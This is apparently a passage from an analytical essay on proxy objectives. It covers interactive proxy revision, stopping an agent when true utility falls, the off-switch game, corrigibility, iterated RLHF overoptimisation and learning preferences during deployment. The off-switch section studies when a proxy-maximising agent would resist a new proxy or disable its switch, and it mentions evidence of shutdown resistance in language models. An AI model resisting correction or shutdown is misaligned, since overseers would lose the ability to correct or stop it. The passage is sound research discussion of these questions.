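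The proof again leaves out the floors, and this time the result can be false. Suppose well-being cannot fall below 7. The first exchange works as before, but in the second the agent cannot lower well-being, so utility stays at 18. The best feasible state, (4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7), has a utility of 19.37. The principal can fix the method by choosing the least sensitive attribute from those that can still fall.

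### What the principal has to know

The principal needs to know both true utility and the constraint to calculate sensitivities. A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that anyone who knew true utility could use it as the proxy. The reviewer added that people often don't know which attributes their utility is most sensitive to, and that in a complex environment it is hard to learn how attributes trade off against each other.

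Neth makes the same objection and adds that, because different attributes enter the proxy in different states, the principal must be able to measure all of them, including any that the original proxy left out because they were too hard to measure.

The objection is strong, but Theorem 3 requires only a ranking of sensitivities at the current state and suitable weights for the rewarded attributes, which is less than full knowledge of true utility. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the principal would choose the right pair even if each estimate of sensitivity were wrong by a factor of two. At (4, 4, 4.36, 7), a 9 per cent error could change the ranking, but if the agent keeps reducing diversity, only about 0.01 of utility is left to gain before the guarantee ends. Rough knowledge is therefore enough when the method can add the most utility, provided the principal stops in time.

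Rough knowledge does not help with an attribute nobody has thought of. Suppose the principal has never considered well-being and keeps rewarding the two most sensitive of the other three attributes. An efficient agent could take everything from well-being first and end at (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0). A fixed proxy that rewarded those three attributes equally would lead to the same state.

The results also do not show that a principal *has to* revise the proxy. The reviewer pointed out that the submitted paper claimed to identify a scenario where interactivity is necessary, but showed only that it is sufficient. The published abstract instead calls some interactivity "desirable". A principal with one fixed proxy can also gain by holding the omitted attributes fixed or by stopping early. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, the principal has to take some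 measure like these, but it need not be a revision.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". The principal constructs the best proxy they can, lets the agent optimise it, and stops the agent when true utility starts to fall. The principal then looks for a better proxy and repeats the process. They only need to notice whether things are getting better or worse overall, without measuring every attribute or calculating sensitivities.

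Neth acknowledges that the rule does not guarantee the best state or even an improvement, because utility may fall from the start. Losses can also add up if the principal cannot restore the earlier state, because each bad proxy lowers utility before they notice.

Delay makes the rule much less effective. Suppose the agent starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and raises ad revenue and engagement quality by 1 each month, taking equally from diversity and well-being. True utility peaks at 20 after four months and falls to 19.48 after five. If the principal learns of this fall immediately, they stop the agent with utility at 19.48. If the news takes a month to arrive, they stop it at 16. If it takes two months, the agent has already finished and utility is 14.14.

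Even a principal who sees a fall in utility immediately may not know its cause. Neth mentions natural disasters and hostile agents, which could lower utility while the proxy is doing good and so lead the principal to stop a useful agent. An unrelated improvement can also hide the damage an agent does, so that the principal lets it continue. A platform can reduce both errors by leaving some users on the old ranking and comparing the two groups. A government that pursues GDP has no such comparison group for the country as a whole.

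Neth finds the rule plausible for public policy, although laws and institutions may keep a policy going after people notice the harm. The rule suits harms that appear quickly and that people recognise. For example, users could see the problem with OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI withdrew it. A slow decline in community well-being would be much harder to notice in time.

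### Will the agent accept correction?

All these methods assume that the agent accepts a new proxy or lets the principal switch the agent off. An agent that only maximises its current proxy has a reason to resist, because either change would usually lower the score it can reach on that proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recognise that their solution works only if the agent does not hinder the principal's ability to adjust the proxy.

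Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell used their 2017 off-switch game to study when an agent would cooperate. As *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes it, the agent wants to benefit a person but is unsure what the person prefers. It can act directly, or act under supervision and let the person correct it.

Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −10 to the person, and the agent thinks it is good with probability 0.6. Acting directly is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 6 on average if the person always judges correctly, because they will allow the good action and stop the bad one. If the person is right with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 4, which is better than acting only if p is above 0.6. An agent that is 95 per cent sure the action is good gains from waiting only if the person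 is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

The incentive to wait therefore weakens if the agent is overconfident or the person is unreliable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also names both conditions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a condition that the game's inventors had already pointed out. If the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The paper also cites a result by Milli and colleagues that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows their orders literally.

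The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model treats its proxy as settled, so the argument from the off-switch game gives it no reason to wait.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead builds *corrigibility*, or willingness to accept correction, into the objective. It shows that a small set of utilities is enough to make an agent corrigible in a one-round version of the game where neither side sees everything. In this version, the off switch counts as functional only if the agent is off after it waits and receives an "off" reply. The designers must therefore specify this part of the objective correctly, even if the rest is incomplete.

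Neth thinks it is easier to ensure that an AI system will let people switch it off than to construct the best proxy for every state. He notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

### Learning preferences during deployment

A principal who cannot calculate sensitivities may still be able to say which of two results is better. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* recommends research on using such information to update the proxy while the agent works. The designer can comment on what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may also learn from the environment what the designer wants. The paper proves its catastrophe results only for fixed proxies and does not establish when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

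*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests a method of this kind on a proxy with a known omission, the epidemic reward that leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. The method works in rounds:

1. Train an agent on the current proxy.
2. Collect judgements that compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates real epidemic measures.
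3. Where the original proxy ranked a pair wrongly, learn a correction that mainly lowers the reward for the worse behaviour, rather than raising it for the better one.
4. Add the correction to the original proxy and repeat.

In this task, two updates were enough to do substantially better than the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch. Training on the repaired proxy for longer did no harm in the epidemic and traffic tasks, but it eventually made the results worse in a diabetes task.

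Nobody had to calculate a sensitivity, which partly answers the objection about knowledge. But the researchers generated the judgements from the true reward, so the simulated judges took political cost into account, which real judges might not do.

Developers of language models use a similar cycle. They collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this on a language model with 410 million parameters, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round, but some remained after the fourth under every design they tried. For most designs, the gains shrank after the third round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better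 than using only the latest ones.

Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable but discarded earlier progress. Runs that continued from the previously optimised model often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a revised proxy can always lead the agent back to an earlier state. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that training is less reversible, so a principal who corrects a bad proxy late may not be able to undo the harm it caused.

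Another approach keeps the parts of the objective separate. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a different reward model from each teacher's feedback and trains a set of policies that balance the teachers in different ways. Some of its tests used real human feedback on a simulated running robot. If one teacher judged revenue and another judged well-being, a principal could change the balance later instead of fixing the weights in advance. Each attribute would still need a teacher who could judge it.

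In all these methods, what the principal wants stays the same while the proxy improves. If preferences change too, the agent needs feedback from the principal. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves this for an agent that acts over many rounds while the user's preferences switch a limited number of times. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and two possible actions, and the right action changes once, at a random time. By our calculation, an agent that receives no feedback after acting makes about 250 mistakes on average, even if it guesses as well as possible, while one that corrects itself after its first error makes at most one. This assumes that feedback arrives immediately and identifies the right action, but some harms take months to appear.

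*Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticises most alignment methods for treating preferences as a single objective whose authority never changes. The criticism also applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive model, which updates the proxy but keeps true utility fixed. If a recommendation system changes what its users want, the principal has to decide whether to judge the result by the old preferences or the new ones. Neither Theorem 3 nor Proposition 5 settles that choice.
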